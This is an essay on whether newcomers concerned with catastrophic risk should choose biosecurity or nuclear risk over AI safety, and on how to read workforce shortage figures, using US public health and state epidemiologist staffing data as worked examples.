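# General workforce shortages and shortages of people working on catastrophic risk

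## The career argument and the workers it refers to

Several fields try to prevent events that could kill a large share of humanity, and three of them come up often in career advice. AI safety aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. People in this field study how AI systems behave, test them for dangerous abilities, and work on the laws and company rules that govern them. Biosecurity is protection against dangerous pathogens, whether they arise in nature, escape from a laboratory or are released by an attacker. Work on nuclear risk aims to make nuclear war less likely or limit the damage if one starts.

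Someone choosing a first job among these fields may meet an argument about numbers. It goes roughly like this:

1. AI safety draws far more junior applicants than it can place.
2. Biosecurity and nuclear risk are short of people.
3. An extra person does more good where people are scarce than where a queue of similar people is waiting.
4. So a newcomer should go into biosecurity or nuclear risk.

Step 1 is the least troublesome. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact, attributes the growth of AI safety partly to interest prompted by large language models and partly to deliberate recruiting. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, asked several hundred people in the field how they had entered it, and more than 60% named a particular fieldbuilding project, such as a course or fellowship, among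 the main influences on their choice. So the field is good at attracting applicants, and its research fellowships reject most of them.

Step 3 is a claim about replaceability, meaning the chance that someone about as good would have filled the post anyway. If ten near-identical candidates apply for one job, the person hired adds only the small margin by which she is better than the runner-up. But the step also assumes that the fields matter about equally, which many people doubt. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* ranks pandemics somewhat below AI as a problem, though "probably not massively" below, and advises readers to weigh their own fit as well as the ranking. On that view, a shortage of people in biosecurity could make it the better choice for a given person. The shortage would have to be of the right people, though, which is a problem for step 2 because "short of people"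 can describe two quite different groups.

### Who makes the argument

Writers who make the career argument in public mostly have a small group of specialists in mind. Ajeya Cotra (2025), in *Ajeya's Quick takes*, urged generalists in AI safety to consider biosecurity because it is more neglected. *AIxBio looks pretty bad*, a forum post, suggests that too many people concerned with global catastrophes may have moved into AI and too few may be working on worst-case biology. According to the post, people at the frontier of biosecurity have a clear plan and available funding but lack entrepreneurial colleagues who can take on a big project and run it alone. It recommends that the next three to five such people who are undecided choose biology. This account is second-hand, and the advice offers little guidance to a graduate looking for a supervised first job.

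Neither post cites workforce statistics. 80,000 Hours' *Pandemic prevention and biosecurity* also reasons from the nature of the work. It argues that biosecurity needs founders and operations staff more than AI safety does, because many of its best ideas are physical products that somebody has to manufacture and distribute. *Why work on biosecurity* describes a wider field that includes disease surveillance, fast vaccine development and the screening of DNA orders. Under the heading "More people are needed", it argues that the field needs more workers because biosecurity remains neglected for the size of the problem.

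80,000 Hours' *Where are all the nuclear experts?* claims that the nuclear expert has "all but disappeared" since the end of the Cold War. The term here refers to successors to people like the strategist Thomas Schelling and the astronomer Carl Sagan, who worked on understanding and reducing the threat of nuclear war, and doesn't include reactor staff. In *The Case for More Fun in the Nuke Field*, Manning (2026) writes that the field struggles to get and keep young talent, and he too mainly means disarmament and arms control.

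The argument changes when somebody supports step 2 with a staffing figure from health departments or the nuclear power industry. Under a fairly strict definition of catastrophe, most of the people counted in such figures would not be working on catastrophes. The figures seem to supply the evidence that the forum posts lack because they are large and look official.

### What counts as a catastrophe

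A global catastrophic biological risk, or GCBR, is the risk of a biological event severe enough to threaten civilisation. Gregory Lewis, who wrote 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* while at the Future of Humanity Institute, concedes that it is hard to say how severe that is. As a rough indicator, he uses a death toll of 10% of the human population, which is now more than 800 million people.

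Very few events in history come near this. By the estimates Lewis uses, the Black Death killed about 10% of the people then alive. The 1918 influenza fell short, killing 50 to 100 million people, or 2.5% to 5%. COVID-19 fell further short, with around seven million recorded deaths, though the true toll is probably far higher.

Lewis's example of a disaster below the line is antimicrobial resistance, in which microbes evolve until the drugs against them stop working. He cites a worst-case model in which it kills 100 million people over 35 years and reduces global GDP by 2% to 3.5%. Yet he does not think it could threaten humanity's future, because the worst case is a return to life without antibiotics, which is how humans lived for most of their history. A hospital microbiologist who fights resistant infections may save many lives over a career without reducing GCBRs much.

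Lewis calls his judgements here "highly controversial", and the choice of threshold affects any count of workers. A 2% threshold would cover a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and therefore much ordinary influenza preparedness, while one close to extinction would exclude even some specialists. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected forecasts from subject experts and experienced forecasters, also used 10% to define a catastrophic event. 80,000 Hours reports median estimates of roughly 1% to 3% for the chance of a biological catastrophe by 2100. These estimates should be treated with caution, since nobody has shown much skill at forecasting across decades and the experts were already working on catastrophic risks.

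For nuclear weapons, the comparable event is a large war that harms people far from any target, mainly by reducing the food supply. Burning cities send soot high into the atmosphere, where it blocks sunlight. Temperatures then drop, and crops fail in countries that took no part in the fighting. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production*, estimate that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

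Each link in that chain is uncertain: how much burns, how much soot rises and how long it stays up, and how crops and people respond. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested, found major uncertainties and data gaps at every stage, and Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as divided. The figures in the billions are therefore best read as model results that depend on their assumptions. Even with a milder climate effect, a nuclear war would be a disaster, killing at least tens of millions of people according to 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons safety and security career review*. The review calls it highly uncertain whether nuclear war could cause human extinction, and one reader replied with an estimate of about six in a trillion for the annual risk. Even if that estimate is right,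 a war that starves a tenth of humanity would still count as a nuclear catastrophe.

Preventing reactor accidents is valuable, but it has very little to do with preventing nuclear war. A reactor accident can contaminate land and force whole towns to move, but it does not darken the sky or ruin harvests on other continents, as a nuclear war could.

### Two groups of workers

The broad field consists of everyone employed in an occupation or sector such as public health, epidemiology or nuclear power, whatever they work on. Catastrophe-focused work is work that people choose and shape mainly to prevent or limit worst-case events, such as a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity or a large nuclear war.

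People who focus on catastrophic risk are a small group even within biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, where 80,000 Hours says it is "relatively uncommon" to concentrate on catastrophic risks and engineered pandemics. That field is already far narrower than public health. 80,000 Hours refers to thousands of people who work on pandemics in general, whereas a health department also employs restaurant inspectors, school nurses and people who run vaccination clinics.

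The claim is plausible, but it comes from an organisation that wants more people in this line of work, and it gives no figure for the number of specialists or for how much everyone else contributes. The accompanying footnote covers spending instead. Lewis once estimated the yearly spending that reduces GCBRs at around $1 billion after adjusting for quality, with most of it coming from work that has other aims but happens to be unusually useful against them.

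A county epidemiologist who tracks diabetes uses clinic records and survey data to find the neighbourhoods where rates are climbing, then tells her department where to send its screening and nutrition programmes. If her post stays empty for two years, people in that county will go blind or lose a foot who might not have, but the odds of an engineered pandemic will barely change.

Some engineers build sequencing systems to catch unknown pathogens. Health services mostly notice outbreaks through symptoms, when patients turn up at hospitals or pupils stay at home. They would miss a pathogen that spread quietly and did its harm years later, much as a person with HIV can be infectious for a decade without feeling ill. The engineers' systems use metagenomic sequencing, which reads the genetic material of everything in a sample of wastewater or in nasal swabs from city residents, rather than testing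 for a list of known germs. Software then searches for sequences that show signs of modification or are becoming more common week by week. The work draws on computational biology, sequencer engineering, and disease modelling to decide where to take samples.

A health department's vacancy figures would include the epidemiologist's vacant post. They could easily omit the engineer's, which might be at a specialist organisation such as SecureBio or in a university laboratory, though some national and city governments do this kind of surveillance too. Hiring the epidemiologist also does little to fill the engineer's post, at least in the short run.

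The nuclear pair is a reactor operator and an arms-control verification specialist. The operator works in a power station's control room, adjusting its output and keeping the plant within safety limits. The verification specialist checks whether a country is keeping its promises about its weapons, by comparing declared numbers with what inspectors find or by studying sensor readings for signs of a secret test. If the power industry is short of operators, electricity may cost more or a plant may open late. A shortage of verification specialists makes it harder for rival states to trust an arms treaty or negotiate the next one. Chatham House's *The US and Russia* warns that the two countries need a way to keep the knowledge they gained from data exchanges and inspections, and that layoffs and restructuring at the State Department have reduced the American capacity for follow-on talks.

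These two people may well hold the same degree, so one statistic could cover both. In CSIS's *Losing the Nuclear Edge*, a US Air Force officer who had studied physics describes entering nuclear engineering by chance at a first assignment, coming to enjoy the treaty-monitoring mission, and then taking a master's in nuclear engineering. A survey of demand for nuclear engineers could count that officer alongside the people who design and run power reactors.

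"Nuclear workforce" covers an even wider range of jobs. The Stimson Center's *Securing the Future* (2026) is about people who work in US nuclear security, which broadly means protecting nuclear materials and sites from theft and sabotage. It proposes recruiting more widely by rethinking minimum qualifications and making it easier to move from related fields. The US national laboratories also hire nuclear specialists, and according to the *Nuclear weapons safety and security career review*, most people there end up designing and maintaining warheads. Any of these employers could truthfully report a shortage of nuclear workers, but that would be almost no evidence of openings for newcomers in arms control.

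The broad field still matters for catastrophic risk. In a severe pandemic the county would surely move its diabetes epidemiologist onto the outbreak, and 80,000 Hours argues that many of the best preparations for ordinary outbreaks also help against the worst ones. It also suggests that people who care about catastrophic pandemics may find it easier to start in broader work with mainstream support and move to targeted projects later. This is probably the best reason for a newcomer to care about health department vacancies, but it is a weaker claim than step 2 needs, because it treats the general job as a first stage and depends on the later move succeeding.

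Newcomers who skip the broad field and aim straight for catastrophe-focused work may find few beginner jobs, even where the field badly lacks people. Pacific Forum says that nuclear policy is losing expertise and that career openings are narrowing as government and philanthropic money moves to other issues. In biosecurity, a reply to *AIxBio looks pretty bad* attributes the lack of good routes into worst-case work largely to fear of information hazards, the worry that teaching newcomers about threats also teaches attackers.

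*Is biosecurity oversaturated* describes an engineering undergraduate's search for a way into work on disease sensors and air monitoring. The student found few engineering posts, many of them senior, and LinkedIn listings with 300 or more applicants for each position. This was one person's search on one website, and the number of applicants doesn't show how many could do the job. Still, the result is surprising for a field that is supposed to be short of people.

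Someone who follows the four steps could end up in a health department or a power company, where there are plenty of jobs but little work on catastrophic risk. Or they could fail to get into a small field that has urgent work but hardly any junior jobs. This leaves open which shortage, if either, a new entrant would help fill.

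## Reading a workforce shortage figure

Suppose a government agency judges that it needs 100 staff to do its work properly. It has money for 60 and employs 57. When it advertises, 90 qualified people apply.

The director can truthfully tell the legislature that the agency is 43 people short, even though it is advertising only 3 vacancies. Each vacancy has 30 qualified applicants, so the agency will turn away 87 people. If a careers adviser quotes the shortage of 43 to a student, who then trains and applies, there will be 91 applicants, and the agency will still have money for only 60 staff.

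A bigger budget would help the agency, which would still have enough applicants. With money for all 100 posts, it would have 43 vacancies. It could fill them all from the same applications and still turn away 47 people.

### What a shortage figure can measure

The director's 43 is a need gap:

need gap = staff judged necessary − staff employed

A shortage figure depends on the judgement in the first term. Blank and Stigler's *Demand and Supply* (1957), which examined claims that the United States was running out of engineers, gave two examples of such a judgement: enough engineers to fight a major war in a particular way, or 10% more than a hostile power is thought to have. Blank and Stigler accepted that a criterion like this could be important, but they set this meaning of shortage aside because people who announced shortages normally left their criterion undefined. They also quoted William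 Petty's 1662 proposal to estimate from London's death records how many physicians the whole nation required, and from that how many students to admit.

People continued to warn of shortages without stating a criterion for one. In 1962, a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee warned of "impending shortages" of scientists and engineers. Folk (1968), in *The Shortage of Scientists and Engineers*, complained that the panel never defined a shortage and justified its targets only by referring to national goals.

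A need gap can still be a sound judgement. Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013), in *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?*, recommend looking beyond the market when setting policy, because a market sometimes employs fewer people in an occupation than society would like. They borrow the term "social demand shortage" for this. Many people who worry about global catastrophes would describe their own field that way. It is a good reason to look for money or create posts, and for someone able to found an organisation the need gap may be the most useful number available. An applicant has to split it in two:

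need gap = (staff judged necessary − funded posts) + (funded posts − staff employed)

For the agency, that is 43 = 40 + 3. Nobody can apply for the 40. The second bracket gives the funded vacancies, provided the employer is actually trying to fill them:

funded vacancies = funded posts − staff employed

Vacancies are real unfilled jobs, but a few of them don't necessarily indicate a shortage. People resign and hiring takes time, so Barnow and colleagues expect some vacancies even when supply matches demand. Three vacancies among 60 positions could be ordinary turnover. To identify a shortage, they prefer to look for a rise in both the number of vacancies and the time they stay open. They add that the United States lacks vacancy data for most occupations, which helps explain why people use other figures.

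One of those is a forecast of openings:

projected openings = growth in jobs + workers to replace

If an occupation has 10,000 jobs, is forecast to have 10,500 in ten years, and loses 600 workers a year, it will have 6,500 openings over the decade, only 500 of them from growth. A large occupation with high turnover will therefore have many openings even if it barely grows. The forecast is useful to someone who wants steady hiring and a choice of towns. But the calculation leaves out how many people will apply, so an occupation with 6,500 openings could have too few candidates or too many.

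Comparing jobs with graduates seems to repair that:

projected graduate shortfall = projected jobs to fill − projected graduates

Folk was wary of this kind of sum. Forecasters typically projected jobs by applying past ratios to total employment, and supply by applying past ratios to the number of degrees. Requirements projected this way tended to exceed supply. The number of degrees is also a poor measure of how many people can do the work. In 1949 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics predicted that the country would have 450,000 engineers in 1960. On a comparable definition, the country already had about 475,000 in 1950. According to Blank and Stigler, one cause was that the bureau had badly underestimated how many people became engineers without graduating from an engineering school. A student who reads about a graduate shortfall should therefore find out who else employers hire. If they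 also hire physicists or people trained on the job, a new graduate will face more competition than the shortfall implies.

The last measure is pay compared with pay elsewhere:

change in relative pay = (pay in the occupation ÷ pay elsewhere, now) ÷ (the same ratio in an earlier year)

A result well above 1 suggests that employers are competing for staff, which benefits anyone who can do the job. Economists have traditionally trusted this measure most, though they have also argued about it a good deal.

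### Why economists look at pay

Blank and Stigler used a testable definition of a shortage: the number of available workers grows more slowly than the number employers want at recent salaries. Employers who can't find engineers then offer more money, and some give part of the work to people with less training. The higher pay eventually attracts more engineers. So if the engineer shortage was real, engineers' pay should have been rising faster than everyone else's.

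In the early 1950s engineers earned about a third less, relative to the average employee, than they had in 1929. Relative to physicians, their pay was down 40% by 1951. The Korean War brought a small recovery, but accountants saw a similar rise. Between 1950 and 1953 starting salaries rose by 25% for graduate engineers and by 24.8% for graduate accountants. The two economists thought it unlikely that large firms were holding pay down, since the largest private employer had only about 2% of the country's engineers. They concluded that there had been no shortage up to at least 1955.

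This annoyed people, partly because of the period Blank and Stigler chose. Arrow and Capron objected in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (1959) that complaints about the engineering market had begun only after the Korean War, so the most recent few years mattered more than a trend going back to 1929. Folk, with another decade of data, thought that Blank and Stigler had "simply published too soon". Engineers' pay had risen faster than that of wage earners in general from 1953 into the 1960s, although he could not say the same when comparing engineers with other professions.

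Arrow and Capron also had an explanation for how vacancies could last for years in a free market. Employers raise pay with a delay. If demand grows once and then stops, pay catches up and the vacancies disappear. If demand keeps growing, pay is always chasing a level that has already moved. Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked out the mathematics, beginning with two relations:

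shortage = workers wanted − workers available, both at current pay

yearly rise in pay = k × shortage

Here k stands for how quickly employers react. For a single occupation with steadily rising demand, it follows that the shortage climbs towards a fixed size:

lasting shortage = e ÷ (m × k)

Here e is the number of unfilled posts that rising demand would add each year if pay didn't change, and m is the number of posts by which an extra dollar of pay narrows the gap. Suppose e is 20 and m is 0.01, so that every extra $1,000 of pay narrows the gap by 10 posts. If employers raise pay by $100 a year for each post they can't fill, the shortage settles at 20 ÷ (0.01 × 100) = 20 posts. Pay then rises by $2,000 every year, but 20 posts remain unfilled. If employers raised pay by $200 a year for each unfilled post instead, the shortage would settle at 10 posts.

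The full model has many linked markets, because a firm that can't find a mathematician may hire an engineer instead. Growing demand for one specialty therefore raises pay in related specialties, including those for which demand isn't growing. So a pay rise is decent evidence that employers are competing for staff in that specialty or a related one, but it may not identify which specialty is short.

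If k is close to zero, vacancies keep accumulating while pay barely moves, so anyone relying on the pay test would miss the shortage completely. Folk called this a controlled-price shortage and found it mostly in government and education. School systems paid all teachers on a single salary scale and would not pay mathematicians extra, so untrained teachers taught a large share of high school mathematics classes. Barnow and colleagues make the same exception to the pay test for many health care jobs, where the market does not set wages. Flat pay is therefore only weak evidence against a shortage in the public-sector jobs that concern this reader.

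When pay is fixed and a post stays empty because the salary is too low, a capable person who will accept that salary may be hard to replace. This depends on how many others would also accept it, which could be quite a few in a field that attracts idealists.

Job advertisements are also used as a sign of shortage. Blank and Stigler (1957), in *Advertisements for Engineers*, noted that many observers took the growth of newspaper recruitment as evidence of one, but suggested that salary controls might explain it. The US Air Force had the right to review the salaries its contractors paid, and a firm that could not freely raise its offers might spend the money on advertising. Blank and Stigler found no evidence, however, that the Air Force used this power vigorously.

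Barnow and colleagues recommend looking at a wider set of things employers do when they can't find staff, such as recruiting from further away, paying bonuses, using more overtime, turning down work, lowering the minimum qualifications or training people themselves. The last two matter most to a beginner. An employer who reports a shortage but still requires five years' experience may really be short of staff, but the shortage isn't yet severe enough for them to hire beginners.

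The three researchers looked for such signs among home care workers, pharmacists, physical therapists and special education teachers, four American occupations with a reputation for shortages. They found no current shortage in any of them, which they say was probably due largely to the deep recession at the time of the research.

### Shortage and surplus side by side

Even a careful national figure can average together job markets that have little to do with each other. In *STEM crisis or STEM surplus?*, Xue and Larson (2015) reviewed the evidence on American workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and answered "yes and yes". They compare these markets to taxi ranks. At one rank, taxis wait for passengers, as employers wait for applicants, while at another, passengers wait for taxis, as workers wait for jobs. A citywide total of taxis and passengers would not show which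 ranks were short of either. In their account, workers queue separately by field, degree, location and citizenship.

Universities had more people seeking professorships than posts to offer. Xue and Larson estimated that a typical engineering professor produces 6.9 new PhDs over a career. If the number of professorships stays constant, there is a post for about one in seven of those PhDs, though many engineers take a doctorate without wanting to become a professor. In the life sciences, only 7.6% of new PhDs found a tenure-track job, the usual route to a permanent professorship, within three years.

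Department of Defense representatives almost unanimously denied a general crisis, but 800 funded posts for systems engineers and other technical staff had been open for 90 days or more. These vacancies are much better evidence of a shortage than a need gap is, because the money was available and the posts had stayed empty for a long time. A large government contractor also reported serious trouble finding PhDs in nuclear engineering who were US citizens. It needed only a dozen or so people in each such field, which shows that a shortage can be severe for an employer and still involve very few jobs.

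Some employers were turning away people who could have done the work. One recruiter for engineering startups could not use dozens of applications from qualified foreign materials scientists because the government funding for the jobs required citizenship. Recruiters in and around government worried about finding electrical engineers when national unemployment among electrical engineers had risen from 3.4% to 6.5%.

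Xue and Larson interviewed only 18 recruiters and filled gaps with newspaper reports, so their description of any single specialty could be wrong. It is also more than a decade old, which is too old to guide a career choice now. Their broader finding, that some specialties had shortages while others had surpluses, is harder to dismiss because Folk had found a similar mixture in the 1960s, with persistent shortages of aeronautical and electrical engineers but plenty of civil, chemical, mining and industrial engineers.

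### Four substitutions and how to spot them

The mistake in the career argument usually comes from substituting one quantity for another. A common example is applying a figure for a whole occupation to one specialism. Readers can spot this when the job title changes between the evidence and the advice, such as when a statistic about nuclear workers is used to support a recommendation to go into arms control. Official categories make this easy to do. Barnow and colleagues point out that US statistics put all computer programmers in one occupation, while employers advertise for people who know a particular language. The error can go in either direction, because an occupation with a surplus of workers may still have a few specialist posts that nobody can fill.

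Shortage figures often count the posts judged necessary instead of funded vacancies. Phrases such as "would require" or "to provide an adequate service" are signs of this, especially when the writer names no employer with a budget for the posts. The invented agency's figure of 43 is an example. The direction of this error is more predictable, because the need gap will exceed the number of jobs on offer unless every post judged necessary has funding.

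Employers may also be short of experienced staff when the reader is a beginner. The reader can tell from the job descriptions, which require a doctorate, a security clearance or years of practice. Training more beginners will help eventually, but somebody has to employ them while they gain experience. A tight market doesn't always make entry easier. Barnow and colleagues found that several occupations with persistently tight markets had raised their entry requirements or were considering it, and pharmacists had begun to require a doctorate. But after 1950, demand for engineers with little experience grew faster than demand for experienced ones, so beginners don't always lose out.

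Old shortage figures mislead when people present them as current. A missing survey date is an obvious warning sign, but a recent report that reuses earlier data is easier to overlook. Pharmacists were scarce when grocery stores were opening pharmacy counters and pharmacies were extending their hours, but demand fell after pay rose and posts became hard to fill. Petroleum engineering was an unattractive, shrinking occupation through the 1980s and 1990s, until rising energy prices increased demand for its graduates. Forecasts also become outdated. *Pundits Foresee Stiffer Job Competition In Academia*, in The Scientist, describes how critics came to discredit the idea of a coming "massive shortage" of scientists and engineers.

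Students are especially exposed to this because training takes years. *Workforce Trends in Computer Science* (Bound and Morales, 2016) explains that the supply of scientists and engineers responds slowly in the short run because more people must first finish degrees. Someone who enrols because of this year's vacancies will graduate into a different job market, alongside others who enrolled for the same reason.

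A reader can turn each swap into a question. Without the answers, a newcomer can't use a total such as 80,000 for public health or 375,000 for the nuclear workforce to estimate how many jobs she could get.

1. Which jobs does the figure count, and how many of them involve the work I want to do?
2. Does money exist for these posts, and are employers trying to fill them?
3. Could someone with my experience, qualifications and citizenship realistically win one?
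4. When did somebody collect the data, and what has happened to budgets and hiring since?

For the agency, the second question reduces the shortage figure from 43 to 3. If two of those three posts are for team leaders, the third question reduces it to one. If the director used last spring's staffing list, the current figure may be zero.

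## Checking the public health and epidemiology figures

People who say that American public health is short of staff often cite one of two figures. The first is an estimate that state and local health departments need 80,000 more full-time equivalents (FTEs) to provide basic services. One FTE is the work of one full-time job, even if several people share it. The second figure is 2,537, the number of additional epidemiologists that state health departments would like to have. Epidemiologists investigate the patterns and causes of disease, so this figure sounds more relevant to pandemics. Both figures are need gaps, and the researchers published enough about their methods for a reader to apply the four questions to them.

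### The estimate of 80,000

The de Beaumont Foundation, a US public health charity, and the Public Health National Center for Innovations produced the estimate in a project called Staffing Up. They wanted a number that health departments could use when asking for money. The Public Health Accreditation Board's *Protecting the Public's Health* (2021), the full project report, explains how they calculated it.

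The researchers started from the Foundational Public Health Services, a list of things every health department should be able to do. State and local departments employed about 200,000 full-time equivalents (FTEs) before COVID-19, and the researchers judged that roughly 103,500 of them worked on these services. Providing all of the services everywhere would take about 183,500 FTEs. The gap was therefore 80,000, with 54,000 in local departments and 26,000 in state ones.

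The researchers had detailed figures for 168 local departments in Colorado, Ohio, Oregon and Washington. Nobody had asked all 2,450 local departments how many people they needed. Departments in Colorado, Oregon and Washington had estimated from scratch what it would cost to provide each service in full. Ohio's departments had reported the hours they spent on each service and how close they thought they were to providing it properly, and the researchers calculated the missing hours from those answers. In the simplest version of this calculation, a department that spends 800 hours a year on a service and rates itself 80% of the way to providing it properly needs another 200 hours.

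The researchers then looked for a rule to predict full staffing elsewhere. They tried the mix of services, how rural an area was and several measures of need, but population alone predicted best, so they used it to scale the 168 departments up to the whole country. They had too little data to do the same for state departments, so they assumed that the existing split of staff between local and state departments would stay the same. In environmental health, for example, 78% of staff worked for local departments and 22% for states. If the estimate for local departments was twice their current environmental health staff, the estimate for state departments was also twice their current staff.

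The state estimate of 26,000 therefore depends on the local estimate, and if the local one is too high, the state one will be too. The local estimate is also least reliable for large departments. Departments serving at least 500,000 people account for 17,500 of the missing local posts, about a third, but the sample included only 11 departments serving more than 500,000. The departments supplied the underlying figures themselves, and the report says some respondents struggled with the categories or with estimating costs.

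I would be a mistake to dismiss the estimate on these grounds.

The figure of 80,000 is probably the right order of magnitude for the package as the researchers defined it. The smallest departments, which would have to more than triple their staff, are plausibly stretched. But the figure is a poor basis for career advice.

The de Beaumont Foundation describes the services as "basic, everyday". The results divide the missing posts by type and size of department, not by kind of work, so nobody can calculate the share for pandemics from them. The estimate assumes no budget for the posts and doesn't specify what experience or qualifications the new staff would need. The data all predate COVID-19, and Oregon's go back to 2015.

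Published accounts disagree about whether the 80,000 includes pandemic work. Route Fifty (2021), a news site covering state and local government, reported that the extra staff would not enable departments to prepare for or respond to outbreaks and pandemics. But the National Governors Association (2022) lists emergency preparedness and response among the capabilities in the package. The project report resolves most of this conflict because it excludes only surge capacity, the additional people a department needs once an emergency has begun. A county's permanent emergency planner would count towards the 80,000, but contact tracers it hired in 2020 would not.

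### The count of state epidemiologists

The Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE) has surveyed state health departments since 2001. Its *2024 Epidemiology Capacity Assessment Report* (2026) is a firmer source than Staffing Up because all 50 states and the District of Columbia answered, so it didn't have to extrapolate from a few states. The health departments employed 5,706 epidemiologists and wanted 2,537 more, an increase of 44%.

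CSTE asked departments to count people by the work they did rather than by job title, which captures more of the real workforce but requires judgement about whom to count. The totals omit city and county departments. They also overlap with Staffing Up, whose 26,000 missing state posts would include epidemiologists, so adding the two figures would count some posts twice.

CSTE asked for the "ideal number" of additional epidemiologists that each programme needed to reach full capacity, "regardless of resources", and told departments that it would use their answers to request more funding. It also supplied a worksheet on which the lead epidemiologist in each programme could make the estimate. A tuberculosis lead who knows this has little reason to give a low number for tuberculosis, but she also knows best what her programme is failing to get done. Her answer is an informed estimate of need,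 not the number of people her department plans to hire.

CSTE's two-page summary, *2024 Epidemiology Capacity Assessment* (2025), gives the same 2,537 as the number needed "to meet basic public health needs". Meeting basic needs is a lower standard than the ideal CSTE had asked about, so this wording makes the gap sound more urgent.

Departments also reported 939 vacancies to CSTE, counting only posts that had work waiting and that somebody could start within 30 days, and excluding those under a hiring freeze. Human resources staff were actively working to fill 685. Of the survey's figures, 685 is the closest to the number of funded vacancies, and it equals 27% of the need gap.

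Filling all 939 vacant posts would enlarge the workforce by 16%, since departments already employed 5,706 epidemiologists. The report's figure of 37% is a mistake. It is the number of vacancies as a share of the 2,537 additional epidemiologists that departments wanted.

The survey doesn't break down vacancies by seniority, but departments do hire some beginners. One state epidemiologist described junior staff with master's degrees in public health as "very green" and needing a lot of on-the-job training. The typical entry-level starting salary was about $54,000 and had risen slightly less than inflation since 2021. Civil service scales set this pay, so its slow growth is only weak evidence against a shortage.

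People with data skills seem to have had the best prospects. Departments had 120 vacancies in informatics, which covers the systems for managing and exchanging health data, and were working to fill 113 posts. When CSTE asked states for their three biggest challenges in modernising those systems, 62% named being unable to hire people with the necessary skills, and 92% named uncertainty about continued funding.

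### How much of the need could bear on a worst-case outbreak

Departments wanted 2,537 more epidemiologists, including 1,019 for infectious disease, followed by informatics (249), chronic disease (160), maternal and child health (145) and environmental health (143). They wanted only 58 more for preparedness and disaster epidemiology, which, judging by its name, includes storms and floods as well as epidemics.

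CSTE has no category for work on catastrophic biological risk, so estimating the relevant share requires judgement. A generous count would include every programme whose staff might help detect, track or plan for an unusual outbreak. That means all the infectious disease programmes, COVID-19 response, informatics, genomics, wastewater surveillance, preparedness and the generalists.

A stricter count would drop informatics and the generalists. It would also drop infectious disease programmes that deal mainly with familiar problems: HIV, other sexually transmitted diseases, tuberculosis, viral hepatitis, food and water contamination, infections caught in hospital, and diseases with a routine vaccine. It would keep general infectious disease, respiratory disease, diseases spread by insects or animals, COVID-19, genomics, wastewater and preparedness.

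| Epidemiologists included | Additional staff wanted | Posts departments were working to fill |
|---|---|---|
| All programmes | 2,537 | 685 |
| Generous count | 1,629 (64%) | 432 (63%) |
| Stricter count | 538 (21%) | 156 (23%) |
| Preparedness and disasters only | 58 (2%) | 34 (5%) |

The 64% figure is an upper bound, because it includes epidemiologists who trace food poisoning to a wedding caterer or follow up syphilis cases. Even in the stricter group, most people would probably spend most of their time on ordinary work such as seasonal influenza and tick-borne disease.

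A department can move almost any epidemiologist onto a pandemic. In 2021 nearly a quarter of state epidemiologists were working on COVID-19, although departments had created many of those posts for the purpose. Counting everyone who might help in an emergency would raise the ceiling to 100%, but it would show little about how many people spend their working week making one less likely. A count of posts also can't show how far epidemiologists' ordinary work lowers catastrophic risk.

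The right-hand column is more useful to an applicant. On the stricter count, departments nationwide were working to fill 156 relevant posts in early 2024, or about three per state. They were working to fill 34 posts in preparedness, less than one per state.

Outbreak modelling is one of the specialties closest to pandemic preparedness. Modellers estimate how fast an infection is spreading and forecast cases or hospital admissions. Across all the states and territories, CSTE found only 29 full-time-equivalent staff doing this work, and 79% of departments had none. Yet 45 departments agreed that forecasts would be useful to decision makers in the next emergency. Of the 46 that explained why they had no modeller, 28 cited cost, 24 had not made the work a priority, and 23 cited trouble recruiting someone with the right training. So trained people were somewhat scarce, but a graduate with the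 right skills might still have found no job to apply for. Twenty departments relied on academic partners, which suggests that some of the work was done in universities.

Percentages can also mislead. The largest proportional gap was in mental health, where departments wanted to go from 19 epidemiologists to 80. CSTE's summary highlights a 242% increase needed in tribal epidemiology, which amounts to 21 people. These gaps may be serious for the communities concerned, but neither has much to do with pandemics.

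### A gap that grew with the workforce

One might expect a need gap to shrink as departments hire. Over three rounds of the survey, the opposite happened:

| Year | Employed | Additional staff wanted | Ideal workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3,369 | about 1,200 | about 4,570 |
| 2021 | about 4,136 | 2,196 | about 6,330 |
| 2024 | 5,706 | 2,537 | 8,243 |

By 2024, state health departments employed over 1,100 more epidemiologists than they had considered ideal in 2017. They also wanted more than twice as many additional staff as they had wanted in 2017.

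COVID-19 probably explains much of the increase in the ideal workforce, as departments learned what responding to a pandemic requires and raised their estimates. But the ideal workforce grew by about 1,800 between 2017 and 2021 and by another 1,900 between 2021 and 2024, so it kept rising after the worst of the emergency. New kinds of work had also appeared. States had five genomics epidemiologists in 2021 and 39 in 2024, and they still wanted 80 more. CSTE counted wastewater surveillance separately for the first time in 2024.

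Changes in the survey may have contributed to the higher 2024 figure. The 2024 questionnaire had more programme categories, which gave departments more places to enter a request. Many of the respondents had also changed, since about half of state and territorial epidemiologists had held their position for less than five years. However, the 2017 estimate covered four essential services and the 2024 estimate only three, which should have lowered the 2024 figure.

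Falling performance doesn't seem to be why departments asked for more people. The share of states reporting at least "substantial" capacity to monitor the population's health rose from 76% in 2021 to 84% in 2024, and for investigating health problems it rose from 88% to 90%. These changes are too small to be statistically significant, and "substantial" can mean as little as half of what a department considers adequate. Still, they suggest that departments were doing roughly as well as before, or a little better.

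I think the likeliest reading is that ambitions grow with ability.

A department that hires its first genomics specialist soon learns what a second and third could do, and the extra work may be well worth paying for. As a share of the workforce, the gap rose from 36% in 2017 to 53% in 2021, then fell to 44% in 2024, but newcomers can't treat either change as evidence that jobs became easier or harder to find.

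### A European comparison

In 2024 the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) surveyed the public health workforce in the European Union and European Economic Area. According to ECDC (2025), several member states had asked for help assessing their existing capacity, the gaps in it and the investment needed to close them.

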